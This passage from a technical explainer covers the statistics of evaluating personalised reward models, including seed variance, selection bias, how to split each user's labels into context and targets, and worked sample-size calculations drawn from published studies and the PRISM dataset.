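The smaller differences may not be significant. Franzone and colleagues describe training on general and legal pairs together as the strongest option. On 280 legal pairs (the test set plus the development set), one such run of Ministral-8B scored 85.0 per cent, compared with 81.8 for a run trained on legal pairs alone. Both runs used legal pairs with balanced response lengths. The nine-pair lead would be significant only if the two models disagreed on at most 17 of the 280. For Gemma 2-2B, the other language model they tried, the lead was one pair.

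Comparisons within categories are weaker still. The legal test set has 138 pairs about whether to refuse, 12 about faithfulness to the passages, four about correctness and two about completeness. No result on four pairs can be significant, because even a result where all four favor the same model would happen by chance one time in eight.

### Luck in training and luck in the pairs

Training a reward model involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which depend on a number called the seed. Franzone and colleagues trained their best version of Ministral-8B with three seeds and measured accuracies of 72.7, 71.6 and 71.9 per cent on the 373 general pairs. The standard deviation of the three accuracies is 0.6 points, while the Wilson interval for each one is about nine points wide.

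The figure of 0.6 describes how much the score would change if someone trained the model again and tested it on the same pairs. The Wilson interval describes how much it would change with new pairs and the same trained model. A developer deciding which of two finished models to release needs only the second kind of uncertainty. A researcher who claims that one training method is better than another needs both. For two methods with R training runs each, the variance of the difference is roughly

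2σ²/R + d/n,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 0.6 points, three runs, 373 pairs and a discordant share of 20 per cent, training luck contributes a standard error of 0.5 points and the choice of pairs contributes 2.3. More pairs would help a lot and more runs hardly at all.

Variation between training runs can also add more error than the choice of pairs. In the runs by Rezk and colleagues, LoRe's accuracy on researchers' titles had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so the average of three runs has a standard error of 4.6 points. The 126 test users made about 6,200 choices, and even if only half of these counted towards the score, the choice of pairs would contribute a standard error of less than one point. More target pairs would do little for that comparison until someone had trained the model more times.

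Three runs give only a rough idea of σ. If results vary normally, a standard deviation of 0.6 points from three runs is compatible with a true value between 0.3 and nearly 4 points. Scoring three runs on the same 373 pairs also does not produce 1,119 independent results, because a pair that is difficult for one run is likely to be difficult for the others.

### The best of several models looks too good

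Suppose a developer scores ten equally good models and keeps the one with the highest accuracy. The winner is the model whose score was raised most by sampling error. If the sampling errors are independent, its score will be on average 1.54 standard errors above its true accuracy. With 300 pairs and a true accuracy of 75 per cent, that is 3.8 percentage points. The excess grows slowly with the number of models, from 0.56 standard errors for two to 2.5 for a hundred.

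Scoring models on the same pairs makes the selection effect smaller, because the models share some of their sampling error. If any two of the ten models disagree on a share d of the n pairs, the excess is about 1.54 × √(d/2n). For 300 pairs and a discordant share of 10 per cent, the excess is 2.0 points. It is also smaller if one model is clearly better than the rest, because the top score then seldom depends on chance.

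Any choice made on the target set has this effect, including the choice of training settings. Franzone and colleagues tried 11 combinations of settings on their 373 general test pairs and used the best one for their final model, which they scored on the same pairs. The 11 scores ranged from 69.4 to 73.7 per cent. If all the combinations had been equally good, with a discordant share of 10 per cent, the best score would have been about 1.8 points too high. Training the final model afresh removed any luck from the earlier training run, but the chosen settings may still have happened to suit those 373 pairs. The bias is probably small, since the winning settings included a standard default, and it could account for very little of a 16-point gain.

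The remedy is for the developer to pick a model on one set and then score only that model, once, on a separate final set that played no part in any choice. If the claim is about new users, the final set should come from people who contributed no data to training or selection. She can also score the context-free baseline on the final set, because she chose it in advance and its score therefore has no selection bias.

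### Dividing one user's labels

Every label a test user provides can serve as context or count towards the score, but a single prediction can't use it for both. In PRISM the new users made about 14.5 choices each. For a user with 14 choices and a model that is right 70 per cent of the time, the trade-off looks like this:

| Context pairs | Scored pairs | Standard error for one user (points) | Standard error for the average of 139 users (points) |
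|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 14.5 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 7 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 22.9 | 1.9 |

The last column leaves out differences between users. Only the average is usable in any row, so the number of context pairs in the test should match the number real users will supply. A score measured with ten context pairs is weak evidence of accuracy in a product that asks users for three.

The table is based on a fixed split, in which the researcher divides each user's labels into context and targets once, as Rezk and colleagues do. This is simple, and the context can come from a user's earlier choices and the targets from later ones, as they would in practice. But four of the 14 labels never count towards the score, and the result depends on which four the model received as context.

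Repeated splits use the labels more fully. The researcher draws four context pairs at random, scores the other ten, and repeats this many times. Over enough draws, every label serves as a target, and the effect of which pairs were chosen as context averages out. A hundred splits produce 1,000 predictions, and treating these as independent would give a standard error of 1.4 points for one user. But they are not independent, because two random splits share about seven of their ten targets on average. With only 14 labels, the true standard error cannot be much below the 12 points that 14 independent pairs would give.

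In the extreme case, leave-one-out, the model predicts each of the 14 choices from the other 13, so every label is scored once and the context is as large as possible. This takes little compute for a model that reads the context in a single pass, but more for one that must be refitted 14 times. It measures accuracy with 13 context pairs, which may be more than any real user would provide.

The 14 predictions are not independent, because each label also appears in the context for the other 13. For example, a user might choose between short and long answers by tossing a coin, while the model predicts whichever length is more common in the context. If she chooses short seven times and long seven times, the context for each short choice contains six short and seven long choices, so the model wrongly predicts long. The reverse happens for each long choice, and the model scores zero out of 14.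 If she had chosen short ten times, it would have scored ten. Over many such users, the average accuracy is 50 per cent, as it should be, but the standard deviation between users is 26 points, twice what 14 independent predictions would give.

When scores are averaged over users, a standard error computed from the spread of the per-user scores already accounts for all these dependencies, because the users are independent of each other even when the splits are not.

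### Targets in training and targets in the test

Kobalczyk and colleagues use 20 target pairs per task in both training and testing, but the number has a different effect in each. During training, the target pairs determine the gradient, the direction in which the next step adjusts the model's parameters. Fewer targets make the gradient noisier. Including more tasks in each step reduces the noise and also adds other users' tastes.

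Noise in one training step does little harm because later steps, each with newly drawn pairs, can correct it, but no later step corrects the noise in a test result. Training runs for up to 450 steps, each with 64 tasks of 20 targets, so it can process 576,000 target labels from a pool of 28,763 pairs, using each pair about 20 times.

An extra target also takes more compute in policy training than in their reward model. The reward model's encoder reads the context once per task, so each extra target adds only two passes through a small decoder. In policy training, each target sends two whole responses through a language model, so they use fewer targets and at most six context pairs instead of ten. These training limits don't affect how many pairs a test of the finished policy needs.

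### Choosing the size

A developer can choose the size of a target set by taking the steps below in order. The example assumes she wants to know whether a conditional model beats an ordinary one by at least 5 points for new users who have each labelled five pairs.

1. Fix the number of context pairs at what users will really provide, here five, and find out how many labels a test user will tolerate. If the answer is 15, there are ten scored pairs per user.
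2. Run a pilot with 20 or 30 users. Score both models on the same pairs and compute S, the standard deviation of the users' differences in accuracy. Suppose that it is 17 points.
3. Compute the number of users. With δ at 0.05, U = 7.84 × 0.17² / 0.05², or about 90. A pilot of 20 users can easily misjudge S² by a third, so 120 would be safer. If there are many models to compare, raise the number further.
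4. Set aside other users for the final score. Under the previous section's assumptions about how much users vary, about 43 users with ten scored pairs each would give the chosen model's accuracy to within 5 points.
5. If the claim concerns a training method, train each model at least three times, and add runs instead of pairs if the results differ more between runs than the choice of pairs can explain.

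If there aren't enough users, the same formula gives the smallest difference a test on the available users can detect, 2.8 × S / √U. With S at 17 points, a test on PRISM's 139 new users could reliably detect a difference of about 4 points. On the full PRISM test set, the ordinary reward model led the best personalised one by 1.8 points, and confirming a lead of that size would take about 700 users.
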